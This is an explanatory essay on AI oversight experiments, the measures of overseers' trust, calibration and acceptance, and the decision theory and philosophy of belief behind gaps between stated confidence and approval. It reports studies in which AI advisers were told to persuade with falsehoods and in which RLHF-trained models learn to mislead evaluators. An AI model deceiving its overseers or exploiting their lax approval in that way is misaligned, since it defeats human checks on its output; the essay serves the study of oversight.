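# Stated confidence and actual acceptance in AI oversight experiments

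## Oversight experiments and what they record about the overseer

In an AI oversight experiment, a person or an AI model judges the output of another AI that may be wrong or misleading. The experimenters know the correct answer but withhold it from the judge. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave students an AI adviser that argued for the wrong answer in four conversations in a row. The students afterwards rated its reliability 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% of them adopted its answer in the fifth and final conversation.

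Both numbers describe the same people, and either could be taken as a measure of how much they trusted the system. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three things that are ordinarily all called trust: perceived trustworthiness (an assessment of what the system is like), trust (a willingness to rely on it) and trusting behaviour (relying on its output, delegating to it or revising one's judgment after its advice). The paper cites people who report trust in a system but don't use it, perhaps because the risk worries them, and others who call an AI untrustworthy but still revise their moral judgments on its advice.

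The difference between stated confidence and actual acceptance matters for safety because a person's approval is often the last check before an AI's output takes effect. Overseers who report being wary but approve the output anyway still allow it to take effect.

### Putting an overseer between an AI and a consequence

Many of the experiments belong to a field called scalable oversight, or borrow from it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two standard definitions of the problem the field studies. Dario Amodei and colleagues defined it in 2016 as how to align an AI in training (roughly, to get it to behave as people intend) with only a limited amount of human oversight. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues defined it in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) as how to supervise systems that may be better than their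 supervisors at most of the skills a task needs. An overseer can therefore fail because she has too little time, such as three minutes for a job that needs an hour, or because she lacks the knowledge to spot the error however long she looks.

The overseer can be an AI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the field as a search for techniques that could let less capable systems oversee more capable ones, and lists as a core gap that nobody has verified the alignment of the overseer AIs. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports no documented case of a frontier lab using such protocols in production, so most knowledge of them comes from experiments.

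In these experiments, the overseer must be worse at the task than the AI, or at least unable to check everything, but someone must know the right answer in order to score her.

**Sandwiching** uses a task at which an AI is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another. Researchers then look for ways to help the less capable group reproduce the more capable group's judgments. Ajeya Cotra (2021) describes this method in *the case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, with health advice as an example. The language model GPT-3 had absorbed enough text to give better advice about an illness than strangers on Reddit would, but it had no tendency to give the best advice it could.

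Bowman and colleagues turned this into a protocol. Non-experts work with the model and may use nothing from the experts, including existing written material. The experts only grade the results at the end. In their own trial, Bowman and colleagues replaced the experts with answer keys, and for one of two tasks they put participants in the position of non-experts by giving them five minutes to answer a question about a story of some 5,000 words. Participants chatted with an AI assistant, chose one of four answers and marked their confidence on a five-point scale. The researchers excluded two of the ten participants who beat the model's best result unaided, because the protocol requires non-experts who perform worse than the model. Unlike in real oversight, participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which of their habits worked.

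In **debate**, two AI systems argue for different answers and a judge chooses between them. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a training method in which the agents take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The hope is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The paper's theoretical argument is an analogy with complexity theory. A judge with a limited budget of computing steps can settle problems in a class called NP by checking an answer directly. With two optimal debaters, the same judge could settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that contains NP and that most computer scientists believe is much larger. Irving and colleagues granted that success in practice, with human judges, depends on empirical questions about people.

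In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had humans stand in for strong AI systems as debaters. The debaters could read a science fiction story, but the judge saw only their arguments and up to 250 characters of verified quotation per turn. In every round the judge stated a probability for each of two answers and decided whether to end the debate. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, by Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), each of 369 participants read one AI-written debate about a detective story, named the culprit and separately rated their confidence on a seven-point scale.

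**Consultancy** was the baseline against which Michael and colleagues measured debate. One expert argues for an assigned answer, with no opponent to contradict them. The consultant gets twice as much space per turn as a debater, so the judge has as much to read as in a debate. Michael and colleagues intended consultancy as a worst case of ordinary training from human feedback, because the expert has to argue for a wrong answer in half the sessions. It may also be the design closest to everyday use. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that when one person decides whether to accept one model's answer, the interaction is structured like a consultancy, although outside the laboratory the chance that the answer is right isn't fixed at one half.

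**Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF)** uses overseers' judgments to train the model. People rate or rank outputs, developers train a second model (the reward model) to imitate those ratings, and then they train the language model to score well with the reward model. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between whether an output is correct, whether a human evaluator with limited time approves it, and what score an automated substitute for that evaluator assigns it. Developers want correct outputs, but they train the model to maximise the score. A wrong answer that overseers approve does more damage here than in a single conversation, because the training produces more answers like it.

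**Red-teaming** is a deliberate attack, usually on the model. Testers write requests meant to draw out harmful output, someone judges whether they succeeded, and the developer considers the result before a release. Researchers can attack the overseer instead. Jones and colleagues instructed their model to persuade the students as effectively as it could and allowed it to state falsehoods. Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's arguments with padding, jargon, fallacies or repeated emphasis on early information. They did this to the correct side as often as to the incorrect one. If they had rewritten only the incorrect side, they could not have distinguished the effect of the rhetoric from ordinary error.

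### The measures

A *trust rating* is a questionnaire score for the system as a whole, which participants usually give once, at the end. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) used a shortened version of an existing trust questionnaire after 15 decisions and found a mean of 3.22 on a five-point scale. A single question may cover something narrower than its label. For the "reliability" score in the survey by Jones and colleagues, students predicted how likely they would be to follow the adviser's recommendations in a real situation. A different question covered how often the adviser had been wrong.

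*Stated confidence* attaches to one answer or verdict, but studies differ in what the confidence refers to and what scale they use. Participants in the sandwiching trial stated how sure they were of their own answer, while evaluators in the study by Wen and colleagues stated how sure they were that the model's output was correct. An evaluator who is 80% sure that an output is wrong gives it a 20% chance of being right, so a column headed "confidence" could contain either number. Bowman and colleagues start their scale at 25%, the chance of guessing correctly among four options. Jones and colleagues used a slider from 0% to 100% for questions with two options and treated 0% as complete uncertainty, which means even odds. On that reading, a slider setting of c corresponds to a probability of (1 + c)/2, so the average setting of 21% for the questions in the final trials corresponds to a probability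 of about 60%.

*Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and results. Of all the answers to which an overseer gives 80%, about 80% should prove correct. To measure departures from this, researchers sort the judgments into K bins by stated confidence and compute

calibration error = (1/K) × Σ |aₖ − pₖ|

where pₖ is the confidence in bin k and aₖ is the share of answers in that bin that are correct. Bowman and colleagues use five bins, and a bin at 42% confidence with 39% of its answers correct contributes an error of 3 points. They count every bin equally. Many other researchers weight each bin by the number of judgments in it, so that a bin with two judgments cannot swing the result.

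The *Brier score* works on single judgments and needs no bins:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the stated probability for judgment i, and oᵢ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better, and someone who always states 50% scores 0.25. Like the logarithmic score that Michael and colleagues gave their judges, the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that an overseer gets the best expected score by reporting the probability she actually believes. It also reflects a weakness that calibration error misses. If an AI is right 70% of the time and an overseer gives every output 70%, her calibration error is zero even though she cannot tell right outputs from wrong ones. Her Brier score is 0.21, only slightly better than the 0.25 she would get by always stating 50%.

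*Acceptance* is an act. The overseer approves the output or adopts the AI's answer.

acceptance rate = outputs she accepts ÷ all outputs

false acceptance rate = wrong outputs she accepts ÷ all wrong outputs

Wen and colleagues call the false acceptance rate the human false positive rate, and Spillner and colleagues call it overreliance. It is the share of incorrect outputs that the overseer accepts. Dividing the same errors by all *accepted* outputs instead can give a low figure merely because the AI is usually right. An overseer who rejects everything has a false acceptance rate of zero, so experiments also need to report the share of correct outputs accepted. *JuryProbe* (2026) reports both for a panel of AI judges with access to reference texts. The panel accepted 42 of 300 corrupted claims (14%) and all 300 clean ones.

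*Reliance* takes right and wrong advice together. The simplest version is the agreement rate, the share of final decisions that match the AI's advice. But a person may match the advice because she had reached the same answer alone. The *switch rate* removes those cases:

switch rate = cases in which she first disagrees and then adopts the AI's answer ÷ cases in which she first disagrees

Spillner and colleagues found an agreement rate of 0.733 and, among participants who had to answer before seeing the advice, a switch rate of 0.347. Requiring a first answer also significantly increased acceptance of wrong advice, compared with showing the AI's suggestion at once. People sometimes change their minds for no reason, so a switch rate needs a baseline. Jones and colleagues set theirs at (1 − c)/2, where c is the student's confidence, so the baseline is zero for a student who was certain and one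 half for a student who had no idea.

When the answer is a number, researchers can measure the *weight given to advice*:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

A person who first dates an event to 1800, hears 1780 from an adviser and settles on 1785 has given the advice a weight of 0.75, having moved 15 of the 20 years between the two dates. The same formula works for probabilities if the adviser's answer counts as 100%. Jones and colleagues report a related measure, *confidence change*, which is the movement toward the adviser's answer in percentage points, not divided by the distance between the person's initial probability and 100%.

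Besides accepting or rejecting an output, an overseer can check it or delegate the decision. *Checking* is the share of outputs for which the overseer looks at the evidence, or the amount of evidence she opens. *K-Bench* (2026) reports how many files three AI judges opened, along with their stated confidence. The judge that opened the fewest files was also the strictest grader, so checking more is evidently not the same as trusting less. *Delegating* is the share of cases the overseer hands to another person or system. With an AI judge, a rule can do this automatically. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), a confidence threshold of 0.9 would let 3,744 of 4,850 verdicts stand and send the other 1,106 for further review.

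### Twenty judgments, worked through

Suppose an overseer reviews an AI's answers to 20 questions with two options each. All figures in this example are invented. For each question, she picks an answer herself, sees the AI's answer and argument, states the probability that the AI is right, and then accepts or rejects its answer. She can also open the source document. At the end, she rates her trust in the system at 6 out of 7.

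| Her stated probability that the AI is right | Outputs | Correct | Wrong | Correct and accepted | Wrong and accepted | She first disagreed | Of those, accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 10 | 9 | 1 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 70% | 5 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 30% | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| All | 20 | 14 | 6 | 12 | 4 | 8 | 4 |

On each of the eight questions where she first disagreed with the AI, she had been 80% sure of her own answer, leaving 20% for the answer the AI then gave. She opened the source document three times.

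| Measure | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trust rating | one question at the end | 6 of 7 |
| Mean stated confidence in the AI's answers | (10 × 90 + 5 × 70 + 5 × 30) ÷ 20 | 70% |
| Calibration error, bins equal | (0 + 10 + 10) ÷ 3 | 6.7 points |
| Calibration error, bins weighted by size | (10 × 0 + 5 × 10 + 5 × 10) ÷ 20 | 5 points |
| Brier score | 3.40 ÷ 20 | 0.17 |
| Acceptance rate (here also the agreement rate) | 16 ÷ 20 | 80% |
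| Acceptance rate for correct outputs | 12 ÷ 14 | 86% |
| False acceptance rate | 4 ÷ 6 | 67% |
| Switch rate | 4 ÷ 8 | 50% |
| Weight given to advice, where she first disagreed | (47.5 − 20) ÷ (100 − 20) | 0.34 |
| Checking rate | 3 ÷ 20 | 15% |

Her trust in the AI is high and her calibration is fairly good. On average she gives its answers a 70% chance of being right, and 70% of them are. Her calibration error is about 7 points, the same as Bowman and colleagues measured for people working with an AI assistant on the timed stories. She still accepts four of the six wrong answers.

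Calibration groups the overseer's judgments by her stated confidence, while the false acceptance rate groups them by whether the output was actually correct. If she is 70% confident in each of five outputs, she should expect one or two of them to be wrong, and if she accepts all five, she accepts those errors too. Rejecting all five would have lowered her false acceptance rate to two in six, but she would also have rejected three more correct answers.

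The overseer's Brier score of 0.17 can be split into three parts. The first is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, the score she would get by giving every output 70%, the rate at which the AI is right. Miscalibration adds 0.005, and her ability to sort better outputs from worse ones subtracts 0.045. Her probabilities are therefore fairly well calibrated, but she has only a modest ability to tell right from wrong, and she makes little use of it when she decides. She rejected two wrong answers and two right ones, so her final answers are correct 14 times in 20, the same as if she had accepted everything.

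The behavioural measures also differ from one another. The acceptance rate of 80% overstates her reliance on the AI, because 12 of the 16 answers she accepted matched what she already thought. The switch rate of 50% is a better guide to the AI's influence. The weight of 0.34 is lower still, because it also counts the four cases in which she moved from 20% to 30% and kept her own answer.

### What counts as a gap

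Researchers who report a mismatch between what people say about an AI and what they do with it may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

The loosest is a *difference in level*, where one measure looks low and the other looks high, as with 2.5 out of 7 and 61%. Nobody knows what acceptance rate a rating of 2.5 ought to produce, or a rating of 6. Participants in the study by Spillner and colleagues rated the system 3.22 out of 5 and agreed with it 73% of the time. The system was right in 11 of its 15 cases, which is also 73%, so a person could reasonably feel lukewarm about it and still agree with it often. A difference in level becomes informative once there is something to compare it with, such as the AI's true accuracy, a chance rate of switching, or a second group with a better adviser.

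A *weak correlation across people* is a different finding, in which reported trust only weakly predicts who relies more on the AI. Spillner and colleagues found a correlation of r = .25 between trust ratings and the agreement rate, and the same figure for the switch rate. Differences in reported trust therefore go along with about 6% of the variation in each behaviour (.25 squared). They note that researchers commonly want a correlation above .70, or at least .50, before they treat two instruments as measures of one thing. But a correlation doesn't measure the gap between the level of stated trust and the level of reliance. It would be perfect even if everyone accepted outputs exactly half as often as their ratings seemed to warrant. A low correlation also doesn't show that any particular person was inconsistent, because people may use the rating scale differently, or some of them may happen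 to think like the AI. A participant whose first answers mostly match the AI's will show high agreement with hardly any switches, whatever she thinks of the system.

The strictest kind of mismatch is a *contradiction on a single item*. In the invented table, the overseer gave one answer a 30% chance of being right and accepted it. We can see this conflict without an exchange rate between the two measures or a comparison between people. Her choice could still make sense if rejecting a correct answer would be far worse for her than accepting a wrong one, because her acceptance threshold could then be below 30%.

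A trust rating cannot create this kind of contradiction, because it is about the adviser rather than the item. A student may think an adviser unreliable and still find its fifth argument convincing. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, the fifth argument was for the correct answer about half the time.

Several of the designs cannot show an overseer's decision contradicting her stated confidence. Wen and colleagues counted an evaluator as accepting an output whenever her stated confidence was above 50%, rather than recording approval separately. In the debates run by Michael and colleagues, the judge's last stated probabilities served as the verdict. Liu and colleagues did collect a verdict and a confidence rating separately, but a judge can consistently name a culprit and report little confidence if the case is close. To detect a contradiction, researchers must ask the overseer how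 likely the output is to be right and separately record whether she accepts it.

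## When a stated probability and a decision contradict each other

An overseer who gives an output a 70% chance of being right and then accepts it may or may not have contradicted herself, depending on how bad it would be for her to accept a wrong output compared with rejecting a right one.

### The acceptance threshold

Let p be the probability she gives to the output being correct. Accepting a wrong output costs her L, rejecting a right one costs her M, and a correct decision costs nothing. If she accepts, she expects to lose (1 − p)L, because the output is wrong with probability 1 − p. If she rejects, she expects to lose pM. Accepting is cheaper when

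(1 − p)L < pM, that is, when p > L/(L + M).

The acceptance threshold is L/(L + M), where L is the loss from a wrong acceptance and M is the loss from a wrong rejection. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, and an overseer who accepts at 70% is being coherent. With L = M = 1, she expects to lose 0.3 by accepting and 0.7 by rejecting. If a wrong acceptance is nine times as bad as a wrong rejection, the threshold is 90%. With L = 9 and M = 1, she expects to lose 2.7 by accepting at 70% and 0.7 by rejecting, so accepting contradicts her stated probability.

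The formula is standard in machine learning. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) uses it to explain why a bank can rationally refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. Refusing a fraudulent payment gains the bank $20, because it may prevent further fraud, and refusing a legitimate one loses $20, because it annoys a customer. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. For a $1,000 payment, the decision makes a difference of L = 20 + 1,000 = $1,020 if the payment is fraudulent and M = 20 + 20 = $40 if it is legitimate. The threshold is therefore 96%, and the bank should refuse a payment that it considers 95% likely to be legitimate. For a $10 payment, the threshold drops to about 60%.

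An overseer's threshold can change between outputs in the same way, so a single figure for a whole session may be wrong for many of her decisions. The analyst also has to measure every cost and benefit from the same baseline, as Elkan warns. Suppose a good loan earns a bank 1 and a bad loan loses it 5, which puts the threshold for lending at 5/6. An analyst who counts the profit on a good loan twice, as a gain from approving and as a cost of refusing, will get 5/7 instead.

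Some contradictions can be detected without knowing L and M. If the stakes are the same for every output, an overseer who accepts at one probability should not reject at a higher one, whatever her threshold is. The invented overseer who reviewed 20 answers gave five of them a 30% chance of being right, then accepted one and rejected four. Those five decisions are coherent only if her threshold is exactly 30%, where accepting and rejecting are equally good. But there may be an innocent explanation, such as that she rounded 35% and 25% to the same figure, or noticed something about the one she accepted after stating her probability.

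### Inferring belief from a choice

If a probability and a set of stakes together imply a decision, it's tempting to work backwards and infer the probability from the decision. Frank Ramsey in the 1920s, Bruno de Finetti in the 1930s and Leonard Savage in the 1950s built theories of probability on this idea. The probability that an analyst infers in this way is the chooser's revealed belief. Applied to an overseer, the argument needs four premises:

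1. She chooses the option with the highest expected value, given what she believes and what she wants.
2. The analyst knows how much she values each outcome.
3. Her choices fit together across different bets.
4. Offering her the choice does not change what she believes.

If all four hold, her choices fix her probability, and there is no need to ask her for it.

Ramsey illustrated the idea in *Truth and Probability* (1926) with a traveller at a crossroads who takes the road he thinks is probably right, then sees someone across the fields whom he could ask. The less sure he is of his road, the further he will walk to ask. If p is his probability that the road is right, L is his loss from being on the wrong road, and k is his loss from making the detour, he should ask whenever k is less than (1 − p)L. The longest detour he is willing to make therefore reveals p. An overseer deciding whether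 to open a source document before approving an answer faces much the same choice.

De Finetti's work bears on the premise that a person's choices are consistent. He defined a person's probability for a claim as the price at which she would either buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true. Suppose an overseer would pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays when an output is right, and 60 cents for a ticket that pays when it's wrong. Someone can sell her both for $1.20, and she will collect only $1, losing 20 cents whether the output is right or wrong. Prices that rule out a guaranteed loss of this kind obey the rules of probability.

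Savage started from preferences between actions, not from prices. He proved that if a person's preferences satisfy certain axioms, she acts as though she were maximising expected utility with exactly one set of probabilities. One axiom is that an outcome two actions share should not affect which of them she prefers. But the probabilities are unique only if we assume that an outcome is worth the same to her in every state of the world.

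In an oversight experiment, the premise most likely to fail is that the analyst knows what the decision-maker values. An acceptance shows only that p/(1 − p) is at least L/M, which is one inequality with two unknowns, p and L/M.

| How bad she considers a wrong acceptance, relative to a wrong rejection | Lowest probability consistent with her accepting |
| --- | --- |
| 9 times as bad | 90% |
| Equally bad | 50% |
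| 3/7 as bad | 30% |
| 1/9 as bad | 10% |

The same approval could come from a confident overseer who fears errors or a doubtful one who hardly minds them. This is the identification problem for revealed belief. Experimenters can narrow down the overseer's belief by varying the stakes. If she accepts an output when the penalty for a wrong acceptance is three times that for a wrong rejection, but rejects it when the penalty is nine times as large, her probability that the output is correct lies between 75% and 90%. This works only if the announced stakes are the ones she cares about, and a participant paid a few cents per correct decision may care more about finishing early.

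Medicine has a long record of this difficulty. Doctors have a formula for the probability of disease above which they should treat a patient. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives it as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H the net harm of treating a healthy one. Replacing B with M and H with L gives the acceptance threshold. The calculated thresholds have typically looked implausibly far from the ones doctors act on. One explanation is that doctors don't maximise expected utility. Djulbegovic and colleagues add that analysts may have applied the model to the wrong kind of case, or left out how the person deciding weighs harms against benefits. They therefore add that personal weight to the formula, so that a patient who minds a treatment's side effects twice as much, relative to the illness, has twice the threshold.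 But an analyst who can set the weight freely after seeing the choice can make almost any choice look rational, so somebody has to measure the weight separately.

Bets can also fail to reflect belief even when the stakes are clear. In *What Are Degrees of Belief?* (2007), Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek imagine a Zen monk who has degrees of belief but no preferences. No bet could reveal which things he thinks more likely, because he doesn't care about winning. Some people refuse bets because they disapprove of gambling, and others take bad ones because they enjoy it. Eriksson and Hájek conclude that betting behaviour may be evidence of belief, but that belief cannot consist in it.

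Offering someone a bet can also change the belief that the bet was supposed to measure. In *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference*, Rabinowicz and Eriksson point out that whether a person takes a bet depends on her degree of belief after the offer, which may differ from her degree of belief before it. An overseer who had no particular doubts about an output may start to suspect a trick when an experimenter offers her generous odds on its being right.

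Ramsey moved away from treating the inferred probability as a psychological quantity. In a 1929 note, *Probability and Partial Belief*, he reinterpreted it as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility. On that reading, if an overseer's approvals fit a probability of 90%, her choices are consistent with each other in the way they would be if she held that probability, but she might not report 90% if asked.

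### Paying for an honest probability

Experimenters can pay overseers to encourage honest probability reports, but the obvious payment rule rewards exaggeration. Suppose an overseer reports a probability r that an output is right, and receives r dollars if it's right and 1 − r dollars if it's wrong. If she believes the probability is 70%, reporting 70% earns her an expected 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 dollars, while reporting 100% earns her an expected 0.70 dollars.

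A proper scoring rule removes that incentive. Under the logarithmic rule she scores ln r if the output is right and ln(1 − r) if it's wrong, where ln is the natural logarithm. If her real probability is p, her expected score is

S(r) = p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r).

To find the best report, set the slope of this curve to zero:

p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r) = 0, which gives r = p.

The slope falls steadily as r increases, so this is the only maximum. All scores are negative or zero, and a confident error can score arbitrarily low. The expected scores for an overseer who believes 70% are as follows.

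| Report | Score if right | Score if wrong | Expected score at a belief of 70% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 70% | −0.36 | −1.20 | −0.61 |
| 90% | −0.11 | −2.30 | −0.76 |
| 99% | −0.01 | −4.61 | −1.39 |
| 100% | 0 | minus infinity | minus infinity |

Exaggerating to 90% wins her a little more when the output is right but loses her much more when it's wrong. The Brier score has the same property with milder penalties. If she believes the probability is p and reports r, her expected penalty is (r − p)² + p(1 − p). She can influence only the squared term, so she does best by reporting p.

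Reporting a probability under the Brier score is equivalent to making a set of accept-or-reject decisions. Suppose an overseer must decide about one output at every threshold t between 0 and 1, where accepting a wrong output incurs a loss of L = t and rejecting a correct one incurs a loss of M = 1 − t. Reporting r commits her to accept at thresholds below r and reject at thresholds above it. Her losses then add up to r²/2 if the output is wrong and (1 − r)²/2 if it is correct, exactly half the Brier penalties. So an overseer who reports 70% under the Brier score and then accepts the same output at a threshold of 90% has made two conflicting choices, because her report committed her to reject it at that threshold.

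A scored report therefore also depends on assumptions about what the participant wants, just as a choice does. The derivation assumes that she maximises her expected score. If the experimenter pays the score in money and she dislikes risk, she will prefer to move her report towards 50%, where her payment is the same whatever happens. Laboratory experiments are needed to show how real people respond to such payments.

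The incentive to report accurately is also weak when the misreport is small. Suppose the experimenter treats any report above 50% as approval, and an overseer whose actual estimate is 45% would rather approve. Reporting 51% lowers her expected score by only about 0.007. A slight wish to be agreeable could outweigh that, and the experimenter would then record a stated probability and an acceptance that match but both misrepresent what she thinks.

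### Which one is the belief?

Suppose the stakes are known and the payment rule is proper, but an overseer gives an output a 30% probability of being correct and approves it when her threshold for approval is 90%. What does she believe? Philosophers have long debated cases in which people's actions conflict with what they say they believe, mostly using racists and forgetful drivers as examples.

Schwitzgebel's *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* describes a philosophy professor, Juliet, who has studied the evidence and sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent. Yet her Black students never look bright to her on the first day of class, an insightful comment from one of them surprises her more than it should, and the bias affects her grading. Another character, Ben, reads that a bridge on his way to work has closed and understands that he needs a new route, but still drives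 towards the bridge the next two mornings.

On one view, belief is what a person sincerely asserts on reflection. On this view, Juliet believes in equality, and something other than belief produces her reactions. Gendler (2008), in *Alief and Belief*, calls this an alief, a cluster of associated thoughts, feelings and readied movements that a situation sets off automatically. Visitors who step onto the glass walkway over the Grand Canyon believe that it will hold them, but they also "alieve" that they are about to fall. Gendler draws on experiments by Paul Rozin in which participants watched sugar go into two bottles and labelled the bottles themselves. An experimenter then spooned sugar from each bottle into a separate cup of Kool-Aid. Participants were reluctant to drink the Kool-Aid with sugar from the bottle marked "not sodium cyanide", although they knew that both bottles held sugar.

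The best objection to this view is that it draws a line between belief and habit where the mind has none. Gendler separates them on the grounds that beliefs, unlike aliefs, respond to evidence. But Schwitzgebel observes that habits can respond to evidence too, since a person who starts parking in a new lot may turn the right way out of the office without thinking. He also observes that people cling to avowed opinions on matters they care about long after the evidence contradicts them. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* makes a similar case against a second criterion, how well a state connects with the rest of a person's reasoning. Thompson (2016), in *Believe It or Not*, objects to adding the category of alief at all. He argues that existing distinctions, such as the one between a considered judgment and an implicit standing belief, can account for much of the conflict, and that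 the reasons for adding alief would justify adding many more such states.

Alief is a poor fit for most acceptances, because approving an output is usually deliberate. Gendler says that the people in her examples, if asked to bet, would bet on what they say they believe. An overseer who weighs an answer, gives it 30% and approves it is betting against what she says she believes. Alief better fits a reviewer who has clicked "approve" forty times in an hour and does it once more with a doubt still in mind. Gendler did something similar when she borrowed cash because she had left her wallet at home, then searched her bag for the wallet to put the cash away. She also offers a way to tell such cases from ordinary uncertainty. The visitor who crosses the walkway hasn't taken a gamble, so she has no reason to be relieved when she gets across safely. If the overseer is relieved to learn that the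 output was correct, she was probably gambling.

The opposite view identifies belief with a disposition to act. In David Hunter's version, which Schwitzgebel discusses, believing something means being disposed to act and react in ways that would achieve one's goals if it were true. On this view, Juliet believes the racist claim but is alienated from her belief, much as a smoker can want a cigarette and wish he didn't. The view has obvious appeal for anyone studying oversight, because approval is what lets an output through. Schwitzgebel rejects it, but even he admits that if he had to choose, he would lean towards saying that Juliet believes what her daily behaviour reflects.

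He objects that Juliet also argues for equality, reasons from it and is shocked by open racism. Anyone who counts her grading but not these has selected the behaviour to suit the theory. An unusual desire can also explain behaviour that seems to contradict a belief. A skater who believes the ice is thin may not warn the others because he would enjoy watching them fall in, so his silence does not count against his belief. But if any desire may serve as an excuse, no behaviour could ever count against any belief. The identification problem has the same form, because an analyst who picks L and M after seeing the decision can always find a pair that reconciles it with the stated probability.

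Schwitzgebel answers that Juliet neither quite believes nor quite fails to believe. On his account, a belief is a cluster of dispositions to say, feel and do things, and she has only some of them. He compares her to a computer that is stable except after a print job. Anyone who asks whether it's stable should be told about the print jobs. He adds that a single degree of confidence is often an inadequate description because dispositions can split in so many ways. In *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, he defends the demanding standard on practical grounds, arguing that it directs attention to how people generally act in the world, which he considers most important.

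Calling a belief in-between describes a participant's conflicting dispositions without explaining the conflict. The experimenters already knew that she says 30% and approves. To predict her next approval, they need to know which conditions bring out each disposition, and the description doesn't include that.

Rowbottom, in *How Might Degrees of Belief Shift?*, proposes that a person's degree of belief can be highly sensitive to context. On this view, Ben is confident when he reads the email that the bridge is closed, but much less confident while driving. Schwitzgebel replies that this doesn't settle what Juliet thinks about race while she is mowing the lawn, and that she can have a racist reaction and sincerely reject it in the same moment. The proposal is easier to accept for an overseer, because an experiment usually asks for her probability on one screen and her decision on another, which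 gives her enough time to change her mind. Asking for both at once would make such a change less likely, though being asked for a number might influence her decision.

On the other account, fragmentation, a mind can use a piece of information to answer some questions but not others. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, describe Jack, who can't name the neighbour in apartment 23-H but, when asked how he knows Beatrice Ogden, answers at once that she's the person in 23-H. To predict what Jack will do, they draw up an "access table" that lists the information available to him in each kind of situation. In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (2021) they extend this to probabilities, so that one mind has several probability assignments, each tied to a type of choice. An overseer might likewise have one probability available when she states on a form how reliable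 an answer is, and another when she has to decide what to do with the answer.

Norby, in *Against fragmentation*, objects that explaining behaviour by fragments of belief is empty. Calling a fragment active seems to mean only that it is guiding behaviour, so the theory reduces to the claim that people act on a belief when they are acting on it. If psychologists found out which cues bring a given memory to mind, those findings would explain the behaviour without any need for fragments. Elga and Rayo accept part of this objection, and require the situations in an access table to be broad enough to give a systematic description rather than a list of everything the person happened to do. With overseers, an explanation based on poor access can be tested. If an overseer knows that the AI has been wrong in most past cases but this knowledge doesn't reach her decision, then displaying the AI's record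 beside the approve button should reduce her acceptances, including on outputs she has not seen before. If the display makes no difference, poor access to that fact was not the reason she approved.

### Three hard cases

*An overseer distrusts the system but finds this argument sound.* She may be perfectly consistent. Say she thinks the AI is right one time in five. She also thinks that its arguments strike her as sound for 80% of its right answers and only 10% of its wrong ones. Before reading the argument she gives the answer 20%. Once she has found the argument sound, Bayes' rule gives

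(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 67%.

At 67%, she should accept if a wrong acceptance is less than twice as bad as a wrong rejection, even though her low opinion of the system has not changed. But her estimate of her own judgment may be wrong. If the AI is so persuasive that its arguments seem sound to her for 80% of its wrong answers as well as 80% of its right ones, then a sound-seeming argument gives her no evidence that the answer is right, and the probability should stay at 20%. Her decision would still match the 67% she states, so her error would be poor calibration, not a contradiction between belief and action.

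*An overseer accepts because checking is too burdensome.* Adding checking as a third option creates two thresholds instead of one. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer showed that doctors should withhold treatment when disease is improbable, treat without further tests when it is probable enough, and test in between. For an overseer, suppose that a check always reveals the truth but carries a loss of k. Checking beats accepting when k is less than (1 − p)L, as for Ramsey's traveller, and beats rejecting when k is less than pM. She should check whenever p lies between k/M and 1 − k/L.

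With L = 9, M = 1 and a loss of 0.5 for each check, she should reject below 50%, accept above 94% and check everything between. As the loss from checking rises, the middle range shrinks, and at 0.9 it closes at 90%, the ordinary acceptance threshold. A high enough loss from checking can therefore justify accepting at 92% without a check, but not accepting at 70%, where rejecting has a lower expected loss.

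The threshold is lower if the overseer has to do the work herself whenever she rejects an output. If that work adds a loss of 2 whether or not the output was right, L falls to 7, M rises to 3, and the threshold drops from 90% to 70%. Slightly more work would make accepting at 70% the better choice. An overseer who says "I had no time to check" may mean that she had no time to do the work herself.

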